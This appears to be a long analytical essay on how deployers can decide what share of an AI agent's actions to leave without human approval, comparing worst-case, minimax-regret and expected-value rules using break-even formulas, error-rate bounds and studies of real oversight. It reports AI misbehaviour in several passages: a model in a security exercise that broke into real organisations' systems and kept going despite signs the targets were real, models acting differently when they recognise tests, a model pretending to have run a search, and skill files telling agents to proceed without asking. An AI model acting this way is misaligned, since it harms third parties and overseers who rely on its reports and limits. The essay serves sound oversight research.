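# Worst-case, minimax-regret and expected-value rules for deciding how often an AI acts unsupervised

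## How many of an AI agent's actions to leave unsupervised

An AI agent is software, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions as well as producing text. It might run code, edit files, send an email or place an order. Some of its actions will be mistakes, and some of those will do harm. Whoever deploys the agent can make it wait for a person's approval, which takes time and money, or let it act without approval and accept occasional accidents.

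A deployer who knew exactly how often an AI agent errs could calculate how many of its actions to leave unsupervised. Usually the deployer knows only that the error rate lies somewhere in a range. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, has three well-known rules for this situation: guard against the worst case, minimize the largest possible regret, or assign probabilities to the possible error rates and choose the option with the best average result. These rules sometimes give opposite recommendations.

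### What supervision means

A person can supervise an agent before, during or after it acts. With prior approval, the agent shows the command it is about to run and waits for a yes. With monitoring, it carries on while someone watches and can interrupt. With review afterwards, someone reads the finished work and repairs or reverses what went wrong. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents. The developers monitored and reviewed the agents' work, but before an agent started they also restricted what it could access and worked out a plan with it. Twelve of the 17 worked at one company, so the sample is narrow, but Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, found much the same habits in 18 interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners. How closely people checked depended on their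 trust in the agent, the importance of the task, the consequences of the action and how rushed they were.

An action counts as unsupervised if it runs without prior human approval, even when somebody is watching the screen. Prior approval requires a person to decide on a particular action before it can do harm, whereas an interruption can come too late and review afterwards helps only if someone can undo the damage. An agent's unsupervised share is the fraction of its actions that run without prior approval, and an autonomy level is a setting that fixes which actions those are.

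Scales of autonomy are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work, with the SAE levels of driving automation as a later relative. For agents, it adopts the scale that Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) proposed in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which goes by what is left for the user to do. They follow a single request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, through five levels:

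1. As an operator, the user plans and runs the research, and the agent helps on request with a search query or a summary.
2. As a collaborator, the user splits the work with the agent and can take over any part of it.
3. As a consultant, the user comments on the agent's plans and drafts but no longer edits them directly.
4. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck, lacks a password or needs sign-off on a consequential action.
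5. As an observer, the user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A designer can require a very capable agent to ask before every step, or let a mediocre one run alone on simple, well-bounded tasks. This seems right. A better model makes fewer errors, but somebody still has to choose its level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues also raise two worries about the approver level that the arithmetic below has to account for: bored users may approve things without reading them, and the agent may fail to recognise which actions are consequential enough to ask about.

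Deployers do not always make the choice knowingly. Many agents load "skills", reusable instruction files that people copy from one another, and some of these contain lines instructing the agent to proceed without asking. A deployer who copies a skill may therefore give the agent more autonomy without realising it. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, examined 1.53 million skills and estimated that about one in seventeen has such a line. In the sample they labelled by hand, 70% of these lines applied unconditionally. Their automatic detector was right about 80% of the time, so the estimate is rough, and many of the lines are mundane, such as a flag that answers yes to an installer's prompts.

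### How much autonomy people give agents

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives figures on what people actually do. It drew on two sources. The first was interactive sessions in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where Anthropic could follow stretches of work from start to finish. The second was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command or sending a message) made by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic could see these calls only one at a time.

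In Claude Code, users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets every action run without a click, in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with about 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. The two trends are compatible because someone who approves every step has little reason to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them as users gain experience.

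That reading is plausible, but others are possible. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the rise in auto-approval may just come from users eventually changing a setting they disliked. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more interruptions anyway. Software is unusually easy to test before release, so the same shift towards monitoring might be slower, or less wise, in a field where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

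Among the customers' tool calls, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, whereas a cautious planner would generally want more involvement on complex tasks. Claude classified the calls, and in validation it sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the human-involvement figures as upper bounds. That would mean at least 27% of calls had nobody involved, but the true share could be lower because customers may have people reviewing the results later, which Anthropic can't see.

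"A human involved in some way" is a much weaker condition than prior approval, so the unsupervised share could be a good deal higher than 27%. The sample also covers only one provider, over-represents long jobs with many small steps, and mixes real work with security tests. Although 0.8% is a small share, it amounts to about 8,000 irreversible actions in a sample of just under a million.

In August 2026, Anthropic replaced user approval of each action with an automatic check as the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. According to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users had been approving 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions already started with the prompts switched off.

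### The cost of reviewing and the cost of not reviewing

Let p be the error rate, the probability that an agent's proposed action would do harm if carried out, and let H be the average severity of that harm when it occurs. The expected harm from leaving the action unsupervised is pH.

Now suppose a reviewer checks the action first. Each review adds a loss of r, whether or not the action is harmful. The reviewer misses a fraction m of the harmful actions (the miss rate), and those still cause harm. The average loss from a reviewed action is therefore r + mpH.

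The two costs are equal when pH = r + mpH. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 − m)H = r, so the break-even error rate is

p* = r / ((1 − m)H)

Review is worthwhile only when p is above p*. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives nearly the same condition for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Lonkar gives reviewed items a separate residual error rate, whereas the formula above uses mp. Because m is a miss rate, a more accurate agent leaves fewer errors for the reviewer to overlook.

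Suppose a review costs r = $2, perhaps a minute of an engineer's time, a harmful action costs H = $1,000, and the reviewer catches every harmful action, so m = 0. Then p* = 0.2%, or one harmful action in 500. Suppose also that the deployer knows only that p lies between p_low = 0.05% and p_high = 1%. A range this wide can remain when there is little test data or when the test conditions differ from real use.

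| Error rate | Cost per unsupervised action | Cost per reviewed action | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (p_low) | $0.50 | $2 | Unsupervised, by $1.50 |
| 0.2% (p*) | $2 | $2 | Neither |
| 1% (p_high) | $10 | $2 | Review, by $8 |

Over 10,000 actions, reviewing everything costs $20,000 for certain. Reviewing nothing costs somewhere between $5,000 and $100,000.

Assuming m = 0 is optimistic about the reviewer. If the reviewer misses half of the harmful actions, p* doubles to 0.4%. If the reviewer misses 80%, p* reaches 1%, the top of the range, and above that miss rate the $2 is wasted at every error rate the deployer thinks possible. In this model, the worry about bored approvers is a worry that m is high. We can't infer m from the 97% approval rate alone, because most of the commands people approved were presumably harmless. Measuring a miss rate requires an experiment with commands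 known to be dangerous. The same formula applies to an automatic check, with a much smaller r and its own miss rate.

The cost of harm matters just as much. For an irreversible action with H = $100,000, the break-even rate falls to 0.002%, far below the range, so review is clearly worth $2. For an easily reversed action with H = $100, the break-even rate is 2%, and review is clearly not worth $2. As Lonkar points out, no single threshold suits cases with different stakes, so a sensible level of autonomy depends on the kind of action. Monitoring and review afterwards can also lower H, although they don't prevent the error.

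A deployer can also review some actions of a given kind and not others. If u is the unsupervised share, the average cost per action is

L(u, p) = u·pH + (1 − u)(r + mpH)

For any fixed p, this is a straight line in u, so it is lowest when the deployer reviews nothing if p is below p*, and when the deployer reviews everything if p is above it. A deployer who knew p would therefore never gain by reviewing only some of the actions, but under one of the three rules, a deployer who doesn't know p can.

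This crude model omits the harmless actions that a reviewer wrongly blocks. Lonkar lists further complications: reviewers differ in skill, errors can be correlated, work queues up for review, and reviewers introduce mistakes. Most of these would alter r or m, but correlated errors would change the structure of the problem, since many copies of an agent can share one fault.

### Three rules for an unknown error rate

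A deployer who can list the possible error rates but has no probabilities to attach to them faces what decision theorists, following Daniel Ellsberg, call ambiguity. The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, sets out the three most prominent responses. Applied to losses, they are:

- The worst-case (minimax) rule: choose the option whose largest possible loss is smallest.
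- The minimax-regret rule: choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the difference between the loss of the chosen option and the loss of whichever option was best at the true error rate.
- The expected-value (Bayesian) rule: put a probability distribution, the prior, on the error rate and choose the option with the lowest average loss.

The three rules often choose the same option. Suppose the whole range of error rates the deployer considers possible lies below p*. Then an unsupervised action has a lower loss than a reviewed one at every rate in the range. The worst-case rule chooses to leave the action unsupervised because both options' losses reach their maximum at p_high, and the unsupervised loss is lower there. The minimax-regret rule makes the same choice because an unsupervised action has zero regret throughout the range, while review always has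 some. The expected-value rule does too, because a loss that is lower at every rate is also lower on average under any prior. If the whole range lies above p*, all three rules choose review by the same reasoning. Partial review doesn't change these results, because its loss always falls between the other two.

Manski describes this as respecting dominance. Decision theorists agree that nobody should pick an option when another is at least as good in every possible state and better in some. The choice is hard when neither option dominates, which in this model means when p* lies strictly inside the range.

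The running example is such a case, with a break-even rate of 0.2% between bounds of 0.05% and 1%. A deployer using the worst-case rule compares a possible $10 cost per unsupervised action with a certain $2 for review, and reviews everything. One whose prior averages 0.1% expects an unsupervised action to cost $1 and reviews nothing. Both calculations are correct, but by Manski's account each deployer can claim only to have found a reasonable policy, not the optimal one.

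A lower review cost can sometimes bring the three rules into agreement, even if the deployer learns nothing more about p. If the deployer could cut the cost of an equally thorough review to 40 cents, p* would drop to 0.04%, just below the bottom of the range, and review would be the right choice under all three rules.

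## Why an error rate is often known only within bounds

The error rate in the running example is between 0.05% and 1%, a range that includes the break-even rate of 0.2%. A deployer may know only a range because it has too few observations, in which case more testing will narrow the range. But more testing of the same kind won't help if some of the agent's actions go unchecked, if the tests differ from real use, or if the deployer has overlooked something that could go wrong.

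### Too few observations

Suppose an agent takes n test actions and none of them is harmful. If each action does harm with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, a good approximation once n is above 30. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of an operation with no complications so far.

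Lowering the bound to 0.2% therefore takes about 3/0.002 = 1,500 error-free actions. Lowering it to 0.002%, the break-even rate for the irreversible action, takes about 150,000. For a similar reason, it is very hard to prove a self-driving car safe by test drives alone. The formula also assumes that errors are independent. If they cluster, for instance because many copies of an agent share a fault, 1,500 error-free actions are weaker evidence than the formula implies.

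A good agent can easily fail this test. An agent with a true error rate of 0.1%, half the break-even rate, has only about a 22% chance of completing 1,500 actions without a harmful one. After one harmful action, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the deployer needs nearly 2,400 actions in total to get the bound below 0.2%.

The bound is also not a best guess. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) discuss a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. None of the first 167 patients given the new one had a reaction, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old rate, although nothing suggests that the new agent is worse. Using a prior whose average is the old rate, Winkler and colleagues get a 95% limit of 0.11% from the same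 data. Even after 167 clean cases, the limit depends heavily on the analyst's starting assumptions.

### Actions nobody checks

Some uncertainty would remain even with unlimited data. In 1949 the economist Tjalling Koopmans distinguished problems of statistical inference, which come from finite samples, from problems of identification, which remain however large the sample is. According to Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, only stronger assumptions or a different kind of data can resolve an identification problem. Economists call a quantity partially identified when unlimited data of the available kind would narrow it only to a range.

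An agent's error rate is partially identified whenever some of its actions go unchecked. Let c be the share of actions that somebody checks, e the error rate among those, and x the error rate among the rest. The overall error rate is

p = c·e + (1 − c)·x

The deployer can measure c and e. With no information about x, the deployer knows only that it lies between 0 and 1, so p lies between c·e and c·e + (1 − c). *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) gives this result for any missing outcome with a known minimum and maximum.

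Suppose the deployer checks 70% of actions and finds that 0.1% of those are wrong. If every unchecked action is right, the overall error rate is 0.7 × 0.1% = 0.07%. If every unchecked action is wrong, it is 30.07%. Logging ten times as many actions would give a more precise error rate for the checked actions, but as long as 30% go unchecked, the range stays 30 percentage points wide.

Election polls are a much worse case. Dominitz and Manski looked at polling from May 2024 in which 54.4% of respondents favoured Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted responded. Without assumptions about those who didn't respond, Trump's support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. Pollsters get a single number by assuming that, after weighting for things like age, nonrespondents resemble respondents.

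Nobody thinks that every unchecked action is harmful, so a deployer might be willing to assume that unchecked actions go wrong at most three times as often as checked ones. Then x is at most 0.3%, and the upper bound drops to 0.07% + 0.3 × 0.3% = 0.16%. Dominitz and Manski call this a bounded-variation assumption, although theirs limits the difference between the two groups' error rates rather than the ratio.

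| Assumption about the unchecked actions | Overall error rate | Position relative to 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07% to 30.07% | Both sides |
| They err at most ten times as often | 0.07% to 0.37% | Both sides |
| They err at most three times as often | 0.07% to 0.16% | Below |
| They err equally often | 0.1% | Below |

With the threefold limit, the whole range of possible error rates is below the break-even rate, and all three decision rules recommend leaving the actions unsupervised. With the tenfold limit, the rules can disagree. The error rate reaches break-even at a factor of about 4.3, and the logs contain no evidence of whether the true factor is higher or lower.

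Outside knowledge can narrow the bounds a little. If people check the actions that worry them most, the unchecked ones are probably safer. But in Anthropic's study of agents built by its customers, humans were involved in a smaller share of actions on complex tasks than on simple ones. This gives some reason to think that unchecked actions are more error-prone than checked ones, but it doesn't show by how much.

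Manski calls this trade-off the law of decreasing credibility. A deployer can always get a narrower range by assuming more, but then has less reason to believe the result. Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for a precise conclusion that rests on an implausible assumption. A deployer who took 30.07% seriously would be making the opposite mistake, throwing away credible information. Dominitz and Manski recommend working through a series of assumptions, as in the table, to see how strong an assumption the conclusion needs.

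Where possible, it is better to check a random sample of the actions that normally go unchecked. If 1,000 such checks found no errors, the rule of three would put x below 0.3% with 95% confidence. The threefold assumption gives the same limit, but without evidence for it. Another 1,000 checks on the 70% of actions that are usually checked would do almost nothing to narrow the bounds.

A deployer can still work out whether review is worthwhile when reviewers miss some harmful actions. If they miss a fraction m, the rate they observe is p(1 − m). Review is worthwhile when p(1 − m)H is greater than r, so the deployer can compare the observed rate directly with r/H. This works only if the people checking the sample are as good at spotting errors as the people who would approve actions.

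### Tests that differ from real use

Before release, a developer has test results but no logs from real use, and a bound calculated from tests applies to real use only if the tests resemble it. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) point out in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* that if an error rate could change arbitrarily from one action to the next, past actions would give no information about future ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how models perform in tests and in real use.

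Part of the gap arises because a test set may have a thousand queries, while a deployed model answers billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to extrapolate from small test sets to deployment. A query that gets a harmless answer once may still get a harmful one every thousand tries, so they estimate the probability of a harmful answer for each test query. They then use the ten riskiest queries to project how the highest risk will grow as the number of queries increases. Their misuse forecasts for 90,000 queries, based on 900, were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time.

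That is impressive for such rare events, but a factor of ten in either direction is a wider range than the one in the running example. The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) work at OpenAI, so they could use real conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took recent ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then counted how often the new model misbehaved. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the rates in actual use.

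Across three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live product, and calculate that with a perfect replica the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Better engineering might therefore reduce the errors considerably.

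Even so, the replays predicted GPT-5.4's rates no more accurately overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. They did better when a rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, which is when a forecast is most useful. Rates also changed while a single model was in use, often by more than they changed from one model to the next, so even an accurate measurement can go out of date.

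Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because their actions depend on files, websites and other systems that change. Running an unreleased agent on the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead gave another model the original session and a copy of the code, and had it imitate those systems' responses. An AI judge comparing real and simulated sessions mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is encouraging, but the sessions came from OpenAI's own employees, whose work may not resemble that of other deployers.

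Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own sessions and asked whether each was a test or real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of standard tests and 5.38% of real conversations. The format, such as an exam-style question, often revealed that a transcript was a test. GPT-5.2 labelled replayed conversations as tests at a rate much closer to the rate for real ones.

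A test can still be valid if the model recognises it as one. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the surroundings. A task that looks like a test will also look like one in real use, so the model should respond the same way in both. Artificial surroundings are the problem, because they're present only in the test. They could make the model behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nothing is at stake, so the measured error rate could be too low or too high.

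### Risk and ambiguity

A range of possible error rates doesn't come with a probability for each rate. Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment shows why this might matter. One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another contains 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportions. A player wins $100 for drawing a ball of a chosen colour. Many people would rather bet on the first urn than the second, whether the winning colour is red or black.

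No assignment of probabilities is consistent with both preferences. Preferring the first urn for a bet on red implies that red has less than an even chance in the second urn, and preferring it for a bet on black implies the same about black, but the two chances must add up to one. This is Ellsberg's paradox, and it suggests that people treat ambiguity differently from risk, where they know the probabilities. A deployer faces risk when an agent's error rate is known to be exactly 0.2%, and faces ambiguity as well when the rate is known only to lie between 0.05% and 1%.

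Decision theorists disagree about whether these preferences are a mistake. Howard Raiffa replied to Ellsberg that the player can flip a fair coin to choose a colour, which gives an even chance of winning from the second urn whatever it contains. This is a good reply if the player can bet on either colour, but a deployer can't choose sides in this way, because leaving an action unsupervised is always a bet that the error rate is low.

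Putting a prior on the error rate would turn the ambiguity into risk, but Dominitz and Manski object that there is often little credible basis for choosing one. Winkler and colleagues think analysts should use all the information they have, including their own judgment. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the radiologists' long experience with the old contrast agent gave them a sensible starting point for the new one, whereas a deployer has much less to go on when judging a new model's unchecked actions.

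### A possibility left off the list

Ellsberg's player at least knows that every ball is red or black. Decision theory starts from a list of possibilities like this, called the state space. The three rules consider only what is on the list, so a possibility that nobody thought of contributes no loss, regret or probability. Dominitz and Manski therefore describe the theory as dealing with known unknowns rather than unknown unknowns. They add that if the list is incomplete, an option can look dominated when it isn't.

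Anthropic regularly gives its models capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that models had reached the internet during such exercises and broken into the systems of three real organisations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and a longer analysis. The instructions had told the models that they had no internet access, and the testers believed this too. But an outside partner had built the exercises, and a configuration error had left the connection open.

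In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database.

Letting the models work unsupervised was an easy decision for anyone who assumed they were isolated. Breaking into a practice computer would harm nobody, so H would be close to zero and the break-even error rate far above 100%. Leaving the models alone would then dominate review, and all three rules would agree. But the internet was connected, so H was large. The mistake was about the harm an error could do, and measuring the error rate better would not have revealed it.

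Anthropic had also never run a cybersecurity exercise that combined mixed signals about whether the setting was real with a task that had no permitted solution. In July, it thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 session with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

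Anthropic has built an exercise in which software actively tries to provoke bad behaviour from a model. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These figures aren't error rates for ordinary use. Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in practice, so the overall rate of harm is known only within bounds.

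Li and colleagues bound the probability that the next session will contain a kind of failure that testers haven't yet seen. The idea goes back to a method for estimating how likely the next animal a naturalist sees is to belong to a new species. If new kinds keep turning up, there are probably more to come. In an experiment using records of real coding agents, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to establish, with 95% confidence, that this probability was below 10%.

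That is a lot of testing for a modest guarantee, which still depends on testing the right situations. Li and colleagues allow the mix of test tasks to differ from the mix in real use, but only if the tester knows by how much and every real task has some chance of appearing in the tests. Testers who mistakenly believe that an agent can't reach the internet will break the second condition, because they won't include any tasks in which it can.

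## The worst-case rule

The worst-case rule picks the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. It comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, who made it part of a general theory of decisions. His *Statistical Decision Functions* (1949) is one of the main statements of that theory. Wald compared such a decision to a game against nature, in which the deployer moves first and nature then picks the most damaging error rate. Nature isn't really an opponent, and Wald claimed only that treating it as one was perhaps not unreasonable. The comparison fits better when an agent reads messages from strangers, some of whom may be trying to make it misbehave.

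In symbols, the deployer chooses the unsupervised share u that solves

min over u of [ max over p of L(u, p) ], with p between p_low and p_high

The average cost L never falls as p rises, so the maximum is always at p_high. In the running example, a review costs $2, a harmful action costs $1,000 and reviewers catch everything (all illustrative figures). The worst case, in dollars per action, is then

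L(u, 1%) = 10u + 2(1 − u) = 2 + 8u

The worst-case cost is smallest at u = 0, so the deployer reviews everything and pays $2 per action instead of a possible $10. Reviewing half of the actions would have a worst-case cost of $6 per action. The lower bound does not affect the choice, which would be the same even if p_low were zero.

In Wald's theory, the "worst case" is the error rate with the highest average loss, not the most expensive single accident. Comparing single accidents would lead to the absurd conclusion that nobody should ever use an imperfect reviewer. An unsupervised accident costs $1,000, while one that gets past a reviewer costs $1,002 because it includes the cost of the review.

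### When planning for the worst is reasonable

The philosopher John Rawls, who used the rule to argue for his principles of justice, thought it suited only special circumstances. Sunstein (2024), in *'We simply do not know'*, sets out the three that Rawls had in mind. Adapted to a deployer, they make an argument with three premises:

1. The deployer has no reliable probabilities for the possible error rates.
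2. The riskier option could lead to an unacceptable outcome.
3. The safer option guarantees a tolerable result, and the deployer cares little about doing better than that.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle on these conditions. He imagines a choice between two options. The first leads to either getting $100 or being shot, and the second to either getting $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without knowing the probabilities, most people would take the second.

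A deployer rarely lacks probabilities altogether. Sunstein distinguishes pure uncertainty, where the probability of an outcome is entirely unknown, from bounded uncertainty, where it lies within a known range. Economists objected to Rawls that only someone infinitely risk-averse would always plan for the worst. Sunstein thinks this objection fails under pure uncertainty but can work under bounded uncertainty, where the rule may require expensive precautions even though every probability in the range is small. An error rate known to lie between 0.05% and 1% is an example of bounded uncertainty. Deployers may also have records from earlier models, and in OpenAI's replay study the previous model's rates predicted the next model's about as well as the replays did. The premise that probabilities are unknown is therefore more believable for a new kind of action than for a familiar one.

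In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that risk-avoidance, which can apply even when the probabilities are known, is a better foundation for these arguments than aversion to ambiguity. But risk-avoidance can also support giving bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring the others, so it doesn't necessarily lead to Wald's rule.

Severe harm strengthens the argument for the worst-case rule but often makes the rule unnecessary. For the irreversible action with H = $100,000, all three rules already choose review. The worst-case rule is needed only if the error rate might be tiny. Suppose p_low is 0.0005%, so that an unsupervised action costs between 50 cents and $1,000. Review then gives up at most $1.50 and could save $998. This is close to Rawls's ideal case, and reviewing seems clearly right. However, suppose a deployer using expected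 values thought the rate was either 0.0005% or 1%. They would also review unless the chance of the higher rate was below about 0.15%.

Sunstein discusses a similar worry, that the argument is trivial. If people can remove a possible catastrophe for $1, they should, and they hardly need a theory to know that. In *Maximin* (2020), he calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it is likely to reduce well-being, but describes four conditions under which it is attractive. In the first, the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis may support eliminating them anyway.

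Whether review is a tolerable alternative depends on what else the reviewers could do. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and just as many lesser but still very bad hazards, some of them 90% likely. If it spends heavily to remove even one of the possible catastrophes, it may have nothing left for the hazards it can expect to occur. A deployer with a fixed number of reviewers has the same problem, because time reviewing actions that might have a high error rate is taken from actions that certainly have one.

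Gardiner adds that the worst case must be realistic, which matters because the rule depends entirely on p_high. When 30% of actions went unchecked, the error rate could in principle have been 30.07%, which would put the worst cost of an unsupervised action at about $301. Dismissing that figure as unrealistic requires a judgment about probability that, under the first premise, the deployer can't make. Gardiner can fairly reply that calling a threat credible takes less knowledge than estimating its probability. But judgments about which threats are credible can become outdated. Gardiner applied the principle to genetically modified crops, and the philosopher Jon Elster made a similar case about nuclear power. Sunstein remarks that both examples now look badly out of date.

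### What caution gives up

In a 1951 review of Wald's work, the statistician Leonard Savage called the rule ultra-pessimistic and wrote that nobody had offered a serious justification for it. One problem is that the rule compares only the options' worst outcomes and ignores how much the cautious option gives up in all other cases.

Suppose a review costs $9.90 instead of $2. An unsupervised action still costs between 50 cents and $10, so its worst case is 10 cents more than the cost of review, and the deployer must review everything. If the error rate is really 0.05%, the deployer wastes $9.40 on every action to guard against losing 10 cents. Sunstein gives a larger example, in which a regulator following the worst-case rule would ban a technology that might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or might lose $10 million.

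Savage proposed minimizing the largest possible regret instead of the largest possible loss. Wald mostly had in mind problems in which a perfectly informed person would lose nothing, and in those problems the two rules give the same choice. They differ for a deployer, because even the best choice leads to some loss at every error rate in the range.

One reply is to use the worst-case rule only when caution sacrifices little. Sunstein suggests asking how bad the worst case is compared with other bad outcomes, and what following the rule would sacrifice. A decision-maker can answer both questions without knowing the probabilities. The advice is sensible, but it leaves most of the decision to a rough cost-benefit analysis, including whether to use the worst-case rule at all.

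Another reply is that dollar figures understate severe losses. A company that would go bankrupt after losing $100,000 has good reason to fear that loss more than five losses of $20,000 spread over five years. But the deployer can account for this by raising H, which lowers the break-even error rate under any of the three rules, so it isn't a reason to ignore the better cases.

### Test results that change nothing

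Savage also complained that someone who follows the rule may ignore evidence. Suppose a person suspects that a ladder is defective, and falling off it would be ten times as bad as paying for a new one. Under the worst-case rule, the person replaces the ladder no matter how many tests it passes, unless the tests could never miss a defect.

Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2025), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove a general version of this result. Their policymaker can keep the status quo, adopt a new policy or divide the population between them, and has data on the new policy's effects. The theorem has two conditions:

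- In at least one possible state, the status quo is at least as good as the new policy.
- The status quo's worst result across all states is no worse than its worst result across the states in which it is at least as good as the new policy.

If both conditions hold, always keeping the status quo, regardless of the data, is optimal under the worst-case rule. In a state where the status quo is at least as good as any alternative, no use of the data can improve on it. So no policy's worst case can be better than the status quo's worst result in those states. Always keeping the status quo guarantees at least that result, by the second condition.

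Montiel Olea and colleagues assume normally distributed data, but this argument also works for counts of errors. The status quo here is reviewing everything, which costs $2 at every error rate if reviewers are perfect. The second condition therefore holds, and the first holds because p might be 1%. So reviewing everything is optimal whatever the test results are. It is also the only optimal policy in this example, because any chance of leaving actions unsupervised when p is 1% raises the average cost above $2.

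Consider what this rules out. A deployer might review everything unless the agent first completes 1,500 test actions without a harmful one, which is enough to bring the 95% upper bound down to 0.2%. Leaving aside the cost of the test, the average cost per action after it is

2 + (1,000p − 2)(1 − p)¹⁵⁰⁰

An agent with an error rate of 0.05% passes 47% of the time, which brings the average cost down to $1.29. An agent with an error rate of 1% passes about once in 3.5 million attempts. The highest average cost is $2.01, at an error rate of about 0.27%. Wald's rule rejects this policy because it might cost an extra 1.2 cents, even though it might save 71 cents. That seems like a strong reason not to follow the rule literally when testing is possible.

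The testing policy follows the upper-bound rule, which allows unsupervised action once a statistical upper confidence bound on the error rate falls below a set threshold. With the threshold at p*, this is the worst-case rule with the measured bound in place of p_high, so test results can change its recommendation. Manski calls decisions of this kind "as-if optimization" because they treat an estimate as if it were the truth. *Policy Learning with Confidence* (2025) applies the same idea to social policies, choosing the one with the highest lower confidence bound on welfare.

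Wald's theory doesn't justify replacing p_high in this way. Manski points out that data ordinarily make a state less plausible without eliminating it. An agent with a 1% error rate could still pass 1,500 tests by luck, so a 1% rate remains possible. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, suggests recalculating the worst case from the possibilities that remain after seeing the data, which would combine Wald's approach with Bayesian thinking. Manski accepts that confidence sets can make a hard problem easier to compute, but would judge the resulting policy by how it performs across the full original range.

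The upper-bound rule does fairly well by that standard. *Certified Decisions* (Andrews and Chen, 2025) considers someone who can either take a safe option with a known loss C or follow a recommendation that comes with a statistical upper bound on its loss. Losses run from 0 to 1, and the bound fails with probability at most α. If the person follows the recommendation only when the bound is at or below C, their expected loss is at most C + α(1 − C). In the running example, $10 is the top of the scale, so C is 0.2, and with α = 5% the limit is 0.24, or $2.40. This limit averages a loss of at most $2 when the bound holds and at most $10 in the up to 5% of cases when it fails. A deployer who accepts an expected loss up to 40 cents above the cost of review can therefore use test results to decide when the AI acts unsupervised.

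Wald's defenders can partly answer Savage. Sadler (2012), in *Minimax and the Value of Information*, observes that some relevant experiments have no value even to a Bayesian, so ignoring a particular test isn't always a sign of a bad rule. But Sadler also finds problems in which no experiment would have any value under the worst-case rule, which is much harder to accept.

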